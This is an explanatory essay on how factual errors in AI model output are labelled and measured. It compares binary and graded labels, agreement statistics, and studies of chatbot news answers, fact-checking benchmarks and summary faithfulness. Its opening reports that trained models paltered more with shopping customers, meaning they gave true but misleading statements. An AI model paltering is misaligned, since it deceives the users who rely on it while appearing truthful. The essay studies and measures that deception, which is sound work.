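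After the training, paltering as labeled by a model judge increased by 57.8% in the shopping tests and by 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. The researchers also estimated how much each kind of statement worsened the customers' decisions. On their scale, the loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after). In the trained models, true but misleading statements therefore did more damage than confident claims without evidence. A graded scale that treats "misleading" as a milder error than "unsupported" would get the order of severity wrong.

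People found paltering hard to label. Liang and colleagues had ten participants judge each reply in 30 of the broader scenarios, and agreement was barely better than chance (alpha = 0.11). But the participants saw only the user's question and the model's reply, so they had to guess what the model had left out. In a follow-up study, another 300 people read the judge's verdict and reasoning, then said whether they agreed. For paltering, they agreed 92% of the time, though Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict probably influenced them. Neither study shows how well people would agree if they had the missing facts but not the verdict, as an annotator with a trial record would.

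Their instructions also define paltering as *intentionally* leaving out key context. An annotator can't observe a model's intentions, and the reader ends up with the same false belief whether or not the omission was intentional. For measuring errors, it seems better to define the label by its effect on the reader, as the two 2026 projects do.

### Which omissions count?

No answer can include everything in a trial record, so an annotator who looks for omissions will always find some. The instruction in *Latent Causal Void*, for example, is to find any fact that an article contains and a given sentence lacks, and almost every pairing of an article with a sentence would produce one. The program learns at a later stage which of these facts matter. An annotator who followed the same instruction without that stage would label nearly every claim misleading.

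Under most proposed tests, a missing fact is relevant if it would change the reader's mind. Tang and colleagues require it to undermine the conclusion that the claim invites. Li and colleagues require the full story to overturn the first impression, not just add detail. British law has a similar test for medical consent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant.

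These tests are easy to apply to most of the tarvexin record. Nobody's view of the drug's safety depends on whether patients took tablets or which countries they lived in, so those details fail. The liver damage and the two heart attack rates clearly pass.

Other facts matter only to some readers. Suppose the trial had excluded everyone over 75. An 80-year-old patient would want to know that, but a 50-year-old might not care. Annotators can't resolve such a case by studying the record more closely, so the instructions have to describe the reader, for example as someone who asked this question and knows nothing else about the drug.

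The size of the change also matters. If five of the 20,114 patients had suffered liver damage, a reader who believed that tarvexin was safe would be much less wrong than if 500 had. A claim can therefore be more or less misleading, depending on how wrong the reader's belief is and how much harm it could do. An annotator could record this as severity and still label the sentence itself true.

To avoid overusing the "misleading" label, annotators should write down the false belief the claim creates and the missing fact that would correct it. For the claim about side effects, they would write "the drug is safe" and "a few patients suffered liver damage". If they can't write down both, they should not label the claim misleading.

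## How much error do binary labels hide?

Suppose two medical chatbots each make 1,000 claims, and annotators label 100 of each chatbot's claims "unsupported". Both chatbots have an error rate of 10%. But chatbot A mostly gets years and place names wrong, and only 5 of its errors could harm a patient. Chatbot B often gets doses wrong, and 50 of its errors could harm a patient. Patients would be much safer with A, but they couldn't tell that from the error rates.

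The number of dangerous answers also depends on where the harmful errors fall. Half of B's answers are dangerous if each of its 50 harmful errors is in a different answer, but only 5% are if all 50 are in the same five answers. So a chatbot's share of harmful claims can be very different from its share of answers with at least one harmful claim.

Binary labels don't record how much error they hide, so any estimate has to come from studies that graded errors by severity or rechecked existing labels.

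### OpenAI's major and minor errors

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model judge with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI published two error rates. One is the share of claims with an error of either size, and the other is the share of responses with at least one major error. OpenAI also gave the average number of correct claims per response:

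| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

The rate of incorrect claims was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and the rate of responses with a major error was 44% lower. These rates differ in unit as well as severity, because the first counts claims and the second counts responses. A model that makes fewer claims per response has fewer chances to make a major error in each response. The two figures therefore don't by themselves show that OpenAI reduced serious errors much more than trivial ones, or that a binary label would have hidden such a difference.

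The last column of the table allows a rough correction. If 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims were incorrect and it made 5.9 correct claims per response, it made about 0.63 incorrect ones. The same calculation gives about 1.01 for GPT-4o. Incorrect claims per response therefore fell by about 38%, before any grading by severity. Most of the gap between 26% and 44% seems to come from shorter answers. (This assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses when it calculated the rates.)

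Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of incorrect claims, about 70% fewer incorrect claims per response, and 78% fewer responses with a major error. The gap of roughly eight points between the last two figures could mean that the errors became milder, or that the major ones were concentrated in fewer responses.

The same figures give a minimum for the share of errors that were major. In 100 responses, gpt-5-main made about 63 incorrect claims, and about 12 responses had at least one major error, so at least 12 of the 63 claims were major errors. For GPT-4o, at least 21 of 101 were. The minimum is roughly a fifth for both models, so the mix of major and minor errors may hardly have changed between them.

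Severity does affect one comparison. The older model o3 had a slightly lower rate of incorrect claims than GPT-4o, but a slightly higher rate of responses with a major error. The differences are small, and o3 made more claims per response, so this is weak evidence that grading errors by severity changes which model looks better.

There is also some doubt about the judge. OpenAI had people check the claims independently, and they agreed with the judge 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch errors the people had missed. That is a reason to trust the judge's count of errors, but the 75% figure doesn't measure agreement on which errors were major.

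OpenAI tested models on two public sets of prompts, LongFact and FActScore, and used o3 to label each claim in the responses true, false or unsure, without grading severity. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, but readers can't tell from these labels whether serious errors fell as steeply.

### What journalists found in news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters review all 2,709 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters had asked each assistant the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the researchers didn't choose them to trip up the assistants.

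The journalists rated each answer separately for accuracy, sourcing, context and a few other criteria, choosing "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know" for each criterion. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could.

Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and another 36% had only minor issues, so 81% had some issue. A binary scheme would have to either pass or fail all the answers with only minor issues.

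Neither figure is the share of answers that were false. An answer could fail for giving no source, for instance, even if everything in it was true. The published counts show how the issues divide:

| Criterion | Significant issues | Some issues | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 25% | 56% |
| Factual accuracy | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Context | 14% | 31% | 45% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 6% | 17% | 24% |

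The study's own figure for significant accuracy problems is 20%, because it also includes misquotations. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted somebody, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation.

Nearly two-thirds of the answers with a factual inaccuracy had only minor ones. Counting all of these answers as errors would therefore give an error rate almost three times as high as counting only those with significant inaccuracies. For sourcing, including minor problems would less than double the rate. How much a binary label hides depends on what the annotators are checking, even for the same answers.

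The choice also changes which assistant looks most accurate:

| Assistant | Significant factual inaccuracies | Any factual inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 46% |
| Copilot | 18% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 51% |

Gemini has the fewest significant inaccuracies but more inaccuracies overall than Perplexity or Copilot. Copilot has the fewest overall but ranks third on significant ones. The gaps are only a few points, so some of the order may be due to chance, and the assistants had nearly equal rates once the researchers included misquotations. Even so, someone choosing an assistant by its binary error rate could easily pick a different one depending on whether the annotators counted all inaccuracies or only significant ones.

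A single label per answer would have hidden even more about Gemini, making it look far less truthful than the other assistants when its main fault was that readers couldn't trace its claims. Gemini had a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, and EBU (2025) attributed this largely to poor sourcing.

Even a small mistake could be serious. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the police had started the new investigation while his appeal was still under way. Only the order of the two events was wrong, but the BBC's reviewer called the error materially unfair to the police.

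The line between "some" and "significant" issues is still a matter of judgement. The broadcasters gave their journalists worked examples of the difference, and project teams then checked whether each "significant" rating was correct and backed by clear evidence. These checks were probably better at removing undeserved "significant" ratings than at finding serious errors that a journalist had rated as minor. If so, the 45% is more likely to be too low than too high.

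The error rate also depends on the question. 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. A test made up of questions like the World Cup one would make binary labels look more adequate than they are for most news.

These results describe assistants from mid-2025, and ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 by the time the study came out. The 45% figure is still cited, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A Polish readership research organisation presented a replication in January 2026, and *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes its results as similar to those from other countries. *Three separate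 audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right while failing on context and judgement.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, so its own answers give some idea of how the problems change over time. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Significant problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, but significant problems with accuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy at all. The overall rate therefore made the assistants' progress on facts look greater than it was.

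### Ambiguous and mistaken labels

Some binary labels are mistaken, and others depend on a reading that another careful annotator would reject. Seo and colleagues looked for both kinds of label in 1,749 items drawn from 14 benchmarks. Each item pairs a statement with a document.

Each item took about four minutes to review, so the researchers used models to pick out items with suspect labels. Four models labelled every item, and for about 40% of items, at least one model's label differed from the original. Three model judges then examined the reasoning behind each disagreement, and the researchers kept the 344 items for which all three approved the reasoning.

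Two authors read each of these items. When both saw nothing to debate, they counted the original label as a mistake if they both found the model's reasoning correct, and counted the item as a model mistake if they both found the reasoning wrong. They called everything else ambiguous. After they reviewed many of their disagreements a second time, they had 159 ambiguous items (9.1% of the full set), 117 mislabelled items (6.7%) and 68 model mistakes.

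They also sorted the ambiguous items by cause:

| Cause of the ambiguity | Share of ambiguous items |
|---|---|
| The document gives incomplete or indirect information | 38% |
| The wording has more than one reading | 30% |
| The annotator needs outside knowledge | 20% |
| The verdict depends on rounding or precision | 10% |
| Other | 3% |

Rounding, the problem with tarvexin's 20,000 patients, therefore accounts for only about 16 of the 1,749 items. Incomplete information was much more common, such as when a document gives only a person's surname but the statement gives the full name.

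Ordinary model output probably contains more ambiguity than this. Before the search began, the researchers used a model to discard about 42% of the original pool, which it had classified as ambiguous or unverifiable. They also read only a fifth of the remaining items themselves. They warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the benchmarks as a whole.

The researchers then corrected the mislabelled items and moved the ambiguous ones into a separate set called GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 items make up ClearFacts. They compared nine fact-checking programs before and after these repairs, using an F1 score averaged over the two labels. These are the top five:

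| Program | Before repairs | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specially for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. Its score rose, but the three programs that overtook it each gained about 12 points. A developer who relied on the original labels might have chosen MiniCheck over o1 for the wrong reason.

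Because the researchers made both repairs at once, their results don't show how much of the change came from ambiguity and how much from mistakes. If F1 scores behaved like simple averages over items, the GrayFacts column would imply that removing only the ambiguous items would have given o1 about 79, MiniCheck about 78, R1-Qwen about 77 and R1-Llama about 76. MiniCheck would have dropped one place, and the corrected labels would account for the other two. F1 scores don't average this way, so this is only a rough indication that both repairs mattered.

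Even if the original labels for ambiguous items were effectively random, a program should score near 50 on GrayFacts, but o1 scored 9.4. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks follow slightly different conventions for ambiguous cases, but how the items were selected may matter more. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one strong model had disagreed with its label, so programs that judge claims as those models do were bound to score badly. To avoid this bias, the researchers left the four models used for selection out of the ranking, but o1 probably judges many items the same way. Some of MiniCheck's fall may therefore reflect how the researchers chose which labels to question.

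This objection applies less to the agreement between programs, which doesn't depend on the original labels. The two best programs after the repairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

The repairs reduced the number of items labelled as unsupported by their documents from 869 to 693 and raised the number labelled as supported from 872 to 897, even though 159 ambiguous items were also removed. The original mistakes had apparently exaggerated error more often than they hid it. However, the four models that searched for mistakes followed the lenient SAFE-style instruction, so they were more likely to flag a harsh label than a generous one.

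### An audit of VeriScore's labels

Amatya and colleagues measured the two directions separately in October 2026. VeriScore had labelled claims by six versions of a small language model, and two of the researchers independently relabelled 300 of those claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. They had up to ten web search results for each claim and accepted it only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it.

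Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. About a third of the "unsupported" claims should have counted as supported under VeriScore's own standard.

These two rates can be used to correct an error rate. Let u be the share of claims that a checker labels unsupported, r the share of those labels that an audit confirms, and s the share of "supported" labels that it confirms. Then:

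Corrected share of unsupported claims = u × r + (1 − u) × (1 − s)

VeriScore labelled 57% of the claims in the biographies by the untrained version of the model as unsupported. With r = 0.65 and s = 0.97, the corrected share is about 38%. Nearly all of the 19-point difference comes from claims that VeriScore wrongly labelled unsupported.

The correction is only approximate. The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled (kappa = 0.50), and the two rates exclude the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The rates also come from just 203 claims, drawn from all six versions of the model and two kinds of prompt, so they may not fit these biographies exactly.

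Annotators in this kind of audit can't identify true claims that VeriScore rejected because the web searches missed the evidence, since the annotators also relied on search results. Amatya and colleagues tested the effect of evidence separately by checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead. The untrained model's average precision fell from 35% to 14%. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported, so the rest now received the same label as fabricated claims, even though they were as true as before.

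The audit also confirmed "unsupported" labels for some partly true claims. If the evidence covered only part of a claim, the annotators chose "cannot tell from evidence", which the analysis counted as unsupported.

### Concealed and exaggerated errors

The 97% does not show that claims labelled "supported" are nearly always safe to repeat. The auditors applied the same rule as VeriScore, so they too would have accepted "most patients had no side effects". Such an audit can find cases where a checker applied the rule badly, but not flaws that the rule ignores.

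The news study gives a minimum for how common such flaws were in Copilot's answers. The journalists found significant problems with context in 157 of the 675 answers and significant factual inaccuracies in 124. Even if all 124 of those answers also lacked context, another 33 (about 5%) misled by leaving something out without containing a serious factual error. The true number is probably higher, because the two groups are unlikely to overlap completely.

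Binary labels can overstate error in some claims and hide it in others, and the two mistakes can cancel out in the total. Suppose a checker rejects 100 of 1,000 claims. Fifty of those are true or trivially wrong, and the other 50 are seriously misleading, as are 50 of the claims it accepts. The published error rate is 10%, which matches the share of claims that are seriously misleading. But a developer who trained a model on those labels would penalise 50 harmless claims and reward 50 misleading ones.

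## Do more levels make labels more accurate or only add disagreement?

A third label, such as "partial support", means annotators don't have to either pass or fail a mostly right claim, but it also gives them two boundaries to disagree about instead of one. Min and colleagues rejected a "partial support" label partly because it can lead to low agreement. This concern is hard to test by comparing agreement coefficients for each version of the scale, because the same judgements can give a coefficient of 0.46 or 0.77, depending on the calculation.

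### One set of judgements, five coefficients

Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 claims:

| | B: full | B: partial | B: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| A: partial | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A: none | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The two raters agree on 70 of the 100 claims, and neither chooses "none" where the other chooses "full". Each uses "full" for 60 claims and each of the other two labels for 20, so they would match on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of claims by chance. Cohen's kappa is (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.46.

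If an analyst merges "partial" with one of its neighbours, some of the disagreements disappear:

| Treatment of the labels | Matching labels | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 70% | 44% | 0.46 |
| "Partial" merged with "full" | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |
| "Partial" merged with "none" | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |

Ordinary kappa ignores the order of the levels. As *TripleGrader* (2026) points out, on a ten-point scale it treats a disagreement between 9 and 8 as just as bad as one between 9 and 2. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. The penalty for a two-level disagreement is twice that for a one-level disagreement with linear weights, and four times with quadratic weights.

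All 30 disagreements between A and B are one level apart, so the average penalty per claim is 0.30 under either set of weights. If the annotators had assigned their labels at random, one would often have chosen "full" where the other chose "none", and the average penalty would have been 0.80 with linear weights or 1.28 with quadratic ones. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the random penalty, which is 0.63 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights.

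Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so someone could cite 0.46 against 0.69 to argue that the third level hurts agreement, or 0.77 against 0.58 to defend it.

The linear kappa measures how well the annotators agree, on average, about the two boundaries. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, showed that it always lies between the kappas for the two merged versions, here 0.58 and 0.69. A linear kappa close to these binary ones means that the annotators agree reasonably well on both boundaries, even if they rarely agree on exactly which claims belong in the middle.

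A rise in kappa after merging categories is also easy to overinterpret. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in practically any table with three or more categories, merging some pair of them raises kappa and merging another pair lowers it. In one of his examples, 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.49 for the three descriptions and ranged from 0.31 to 0.56 depending on which two were merged.

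For annotators A and B, the only merge that lowers kappa is "full" with "none", which gives 0.06 and combines opposite ends of the scale. On an ordered scale, annotators mostly confuse neighbouring levels, which are also the levels analysts merge, so merging usually raises kappa. Warrens warns that a merged scale may be more reliable but make less sense as a measure.

Kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements affect the error rate. A and B find the same error rate, 40% under the strict rule and 20% under the lenient one, because their disagreements cancel out. If A had been the more generous annotator in all 30 disagreements, they would still agree on 70 claims, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.48. But under the strict rule, A would find errors in 30% of the claims and B in 50%.

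### The drop in agreement on FaithBench

In Bao and colleagues' work on summaries, agreement between annotators fell when a third category was added. Their test set, FaithBench, has 660 summaries that ten models wrote from the same 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucinations, marked every suspect span and labeled it unwanted, questionable or benign. An annotator's label for a whole summary was the worst label they had given to any part of it, or "consistent" if they had marked nothing.

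The paper gives three values of Krippendorff's alpha:

| Categories | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign / unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | 0.58 |

The two-category groupings have no place for "questionable" labels. If the researchers left those labels out, 0.679 comes from an easier set of judgements than 0.58, so the two figures aren't fairly comparable. The researchers don't say whether they did. The first row covers only two of the four labels, so it must leave some out, and the second row plausibly does too. But when the researchers tested automatic detectors on the same summaries, they counted questionable ones as errors, and they may have done the same here.

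The drop from 0.679 to 0.58 is weak evidence against the third category, whether the researchers excluded the questionable labels or merged them with another category. Excluding them would have removed the hardest judgements from one side of the comparison, and we would expect merging alone to increase agreement somewhat. The researchers also don't specify whether their alpha accounts for the order of the categories, which could change the size of the drop.

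Excluding middle grades can also make model judges look consistent. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two models graded 4,160 short answers and agreed on 98.2% of them. In most of the disagreements, one model chose "partially" or "other", grades that the study leaves out of its analysis.

The absolute level of agreement on FaithBench is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose passages whose summaries had divided the automatic detectors, so annotators would probably agree more often about ordinary summaries. But the annotators discussed their disagreements in a second round, and the published figures presumably describe the labels after that discussion. Alpha in the first round was sometimes as low as 0.

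Bao and colleagues argue that low agreement on borderline cases justifies having labels for them. This seems right in one respect, because a binary label would hide the fact that specialists dispute the case. But it gives nobody a reason to trust a particular "questionable" label, and the researchers themselves want a better set of categories. (VeriGray's definitions are one attempt.)

The extra labels did reveal something about the models. These are the five models with the fewest unwanted errors, with the share of each model's summaries that count as flawed under three rules and its rank among the ten:

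| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (3rd) | 56% (3rd) | 67% (4th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5th) | 59% (4th) | 66% (joint 2nd) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth to joint seventh when benign additions count as errors, because it often added reasonable material that wasn't in the passage. Those additions would be a problem for someone who needs a strict record of the source, though perhaps not for someone who wants a helpful summary.

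All the percentages fit a total of 61 summaries per model, not 66, so on unwanted errors Claude was one summary behind Llama and two ahead of Gemini. Those differences could easily be due to chance. With benign additions included, Claude was 11 summaries behind Gemini, which is harder to attribute to chance. So annotators who agree poorly about individual summaries can still reveal a real difference between models. It helps that the same annotators judged all ten models' summaries of a passage, since an annotator who was quick to call things benign would have done so for every model. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't show how current models compare.

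### Three, six and 101 levels

The FaithBench figures come from grouping one set of annotations in different ways. Giving people different scales from the start is more informative. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) did this in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, using 180 statements by politicians. PolitiFact had rated 120 of them on six levels, and an Australian fact-checking team had rated the other 60 on three.

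The researchers recruited about 600 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Each person used only one scale, either three levels, six levels or a slider from 0 to 100. They looked for evidence with a search engine that excluded the fact-checkers' own pages. Ten people judged each statement on each scale, giving 5,400 judgements in total.

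Agreement was very low on every scale, with alpha between 0.066 and 0.131. People using three levels did not agree much better than people using 101, which suggests that extra levels were not the main cause of disagreement. The averaged judgements also matched the experts' ratings about equally well on all three scales.

Averaging ten judgements helps a lot when agreement is this low. If the disagreement is random, the average of n judgements has a reliability of roughly nα / (1 + (n − 1)α). With α = 0.1, that is 0.1 for one judgement and about 0.53 for the average of ten.

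Random disagreement could be most of the reason that average scores for the same statements correlated only weakly across scales. The correlations were about 0.55 to 0.6 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones. Roitero and colleagues took this as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales. But the formula gives reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 for their alphas, and averages with those reliabilities would correlate at about 0.4 to 0.6 even if all the scales measured exactly the same thing.

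The finest scale, a slider, did have drawbacks. Only 25% of the people who started the task with the slider completed it successfully, compared with 35% of those with three levels. The share who failed the quality checks was also higher, at 22% compared with 12%. Many people used only a few points on the slider. About 35% of the scores were multiples of ten, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100.

The mean was the best way to combine the ten judgements, ahead of the median and the majority vote, although it assumes that the levels are equally far apart. A majority vote discards the minority's ratings. If six people rate a statement False, the majority label is False whether the other four rate it Pants on Fire or True.

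Even the crowd's mean scores didn't separate PolitiFact's six levels well. They never differed significantly between neighbouring levels, such as Half True and Mostly True, and they differed significantly between the two ends of the scale in only four of six tests. When the researchers merged the six levels into two, every difference became significant (p < 0.01). With three merged levels, the top and bottom always differed significantly, but neighbouring levels often didn't.

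The researchers merged the experts' levels only after everyone had finished judging and never tried a binary scale, so the study can't show whether people would have judged better with two options. Each PolitiFact level had 20 statements, so merging also created groups of 40 or 60, and differences between larger groups are easier to detect.

It also can't show whether trained annotators would use a graded scale well on a model's claims. The quality checks required participants to spend only two seconds on each statement, and many of the statements concerned the politics of a country they didn't live in. Using a single scale may also have made the task harder. Soprano, one of the researchers, argues in the doctoral thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) that one truth scale doesn't easily capture the differences between imprecise, inaccurate and outright false statements.

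### What a binary label throws away

If three levels don't reduce agreement much, what do they add? The classic argument for keeping them comes from *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983), which calculates the effect of splitting a graded measure in two.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model's claims are less accurate when they concern rarer diseases. Suppose also that accuracy varies smoothly from claim to claim and follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that its correlation with rarity is r. If annotators only record whether each claim is above or below some cut-off, the correlation shrinks to

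r × h / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of claims on one side of the cut-off and h is the height of the standard normal curve there. If the cut-off is at the median, p is 0.5 and h is 0.399, so the correlation falls to about 0.80 of its original value. With a cut-off one standard deviation from the middle, so that 84% of claims pass, it falls to 0.66.

A weaker correlation takes more data to detect. Cohen found that when the true correlation is 0.3, a researcher needs 84 cases to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. After a split at the median, the researcher needs 133 cases, or 58% more. After a split one standard deviation from the median, the researcher needs about 130% more than the original 84.

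The same approach shows how much each extra level recovers. The figures below assume the same bell curve, equally full levels and annotators who make no mistakes:

| Number of levels | Share of the correlation kept | Share of the explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Adding a third level recovers nearly half of what a binary label loses, and further levels add much less. In the last column, about 800 three-level labels are equivalent to 1,000 binary ones. Needing fewer labels is useful if three-level labels take no longer to assign, but this advantage disappears if the extra choice makes annotators' judgements noisier by a similar amount.

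Assuming a bell curve probably overstates the loss for factual claims. Most claims in a model's answer are plainly true and some are plainly false, so fewer fall near the cut-off. If "partial" counts as half in annotator A's 100 labels, the three-level original has a correlation of 0.92 with the strict binary version and 0.88 with the lenient one. Both versions lose less than a bell curve split at its median. Cohen also concedes that the loss in real data may be somewhat smaller than in his figures, and that splitting very skewed data can even strengthen a correlation.

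The loss he describes is separate from annotators' mistakes. Two annotators who agreed about everything would still lose information by using only two labels, and inconsistent labeling would reduce the correlation further.

A binary label can also create disagreement. Suppose two annotators' impressions of the claims' accuracy correlate at 0.8, and each annotator passes the half that seem most accurate to them. They will disagree about a fifth of the claims, and kappa will be only 0.59. Many of those disagreements will concern claims near the middle, where a tiny difference of opinion can put a claim on opposite sides of the line. On a fine scale, the two annotators would have given those claims nearly the same score.

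Extra levels can also change which system looks best. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a competition between programs that identify job skills. The organisers ranked the entries once with binary labels and once with graded ones, and for the twelve best teams the two orders were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means identical orders). The winner under one set of labels came no higher than 12th under the other. The labels recorded relevance rather than truth, and a language model assigned the graded ones. Still, the best entries are often close together, which is when a coarse label is most likely to miss a difference.

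### Rating or ranking

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of judging whether summaries were faithful to news articles. The study used 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection and 100 from XSum, and four models summarized each article. Some workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 and others from 1 to 10. A third group used best-worst scaling, in which a worker sees all four summaries of an article and picks the most and the least faithful.

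Three workers judged every summary under each method. The table gives alpha and the share of summaries on which the workers' ratings or rankings differed:

| | 5 points | 10 points | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, alpha | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| CNN/DailyMail, differing | 88% | 96% | 75% |
| XSum, alpha | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| XSum, differing | 92% | 96% | 70% |

Workers gave identical ratings less often on the ten-point scale than on the five-point scale, so the extra levels did add disagreement in that sense, but alpha rose. This may be because alpha can count close ratings as partial agreement, and a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale are closer than a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale. The paper doesn't specify which version of alpha it uses, but one that ignored the order of the ratings would be an odd choice here. The two groups were also made up largely of different people,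 which could explain some of the change.

The workers often agreed much more about the models than about individual summaries. The researchers split the workers' judgements in half and compared the models' scores from each half. On XSum, the correlation was 0.93 on the five-point scale and 0.95 on the ten-point scale, even though the workers rarely gave a summary the same rating. On CNN/DailyMail, it was only 0.46 and 0.51. There were only four models, so chance differences in a few scores could change these correlations a lot.

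Best-worst scaling did much better on CNN/DailyMail, where the same correlation was 0.88. This may be because many of those summaries were similarly faithful. Workers who rated them could give several the same high score, while workers who chose a best and a worst had to look for differences. On XSum, where quality varied more, the correlation was slightly higher for ratings than for best-worst scaling.

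Ranking can also require few judgements. Choosing the best and worst of four items settles five of the six possible comparisons between them. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested both methods on how positive or negative words and phrases are, and found that three best-worst judgements per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term.

Ranking doesn't produce an error rate, because four summaries are ordered from most to least faithful whether all of them are false or all are perfect. It also requires annotators to compare flaws that may have little in common. For example, it isn't obvious whether "the trial ended in 2022", which is a year off, is more or less true than "tarvexin halved heart attacks". Ranking is therefore useful to a developer choosing between two versions of a model, but not to a patient who wants to know how often the model is wrong.

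A more recent experiment found no clear benefit from a wider scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students rated 150 items from six benchmarks three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The reliability of their average rating was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, which corresponds to about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student.

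The students could use fractions on all three scales, such as 3.5 out of 5, so the experiment tests the range of the numbers more than the number of levels. The reliability figures also mix very different tasks, and people easily agree that a slur is more toxic than a polite sentence. For the 25 items from TruthfulQA, the test about common falsehoods, the students' average rating had a reliability of 0.88 on the 0 to 5 scale, which corresponds to only about 0.38 for one student's ratings.

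One result suggests that model judges may be more accurate with fewer levels. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models scored the political leaning of sentences, and their agreement with human labels, measured by F1, fell from 0.58 on a three-point scale to 0.48 on a 21-point scale. But the human labels described the outlet that published each sentence, not the sentence itself, so it isn't clear that the three-point scores were more accurate.

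None of these experiments had people label the same factual claims with both a binary scale and a graded one, which is the comparison that would answer the question. Merging levels afterwards is a poor substitute, because people may behave differently when a middle level is available. An annotator who would have searched for another ten minutes before choosing "supported" or "unsupported" might choose "partial" and stop searching.

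### Slips and different readings

An agreement coefficient combines at least two kinds of disagreement. Annotators sometimes make mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence in the source or clicking the wrong button. They also interpret the labels differently, for example when one annotator thinks "full support" allows rounding and another doesn't.

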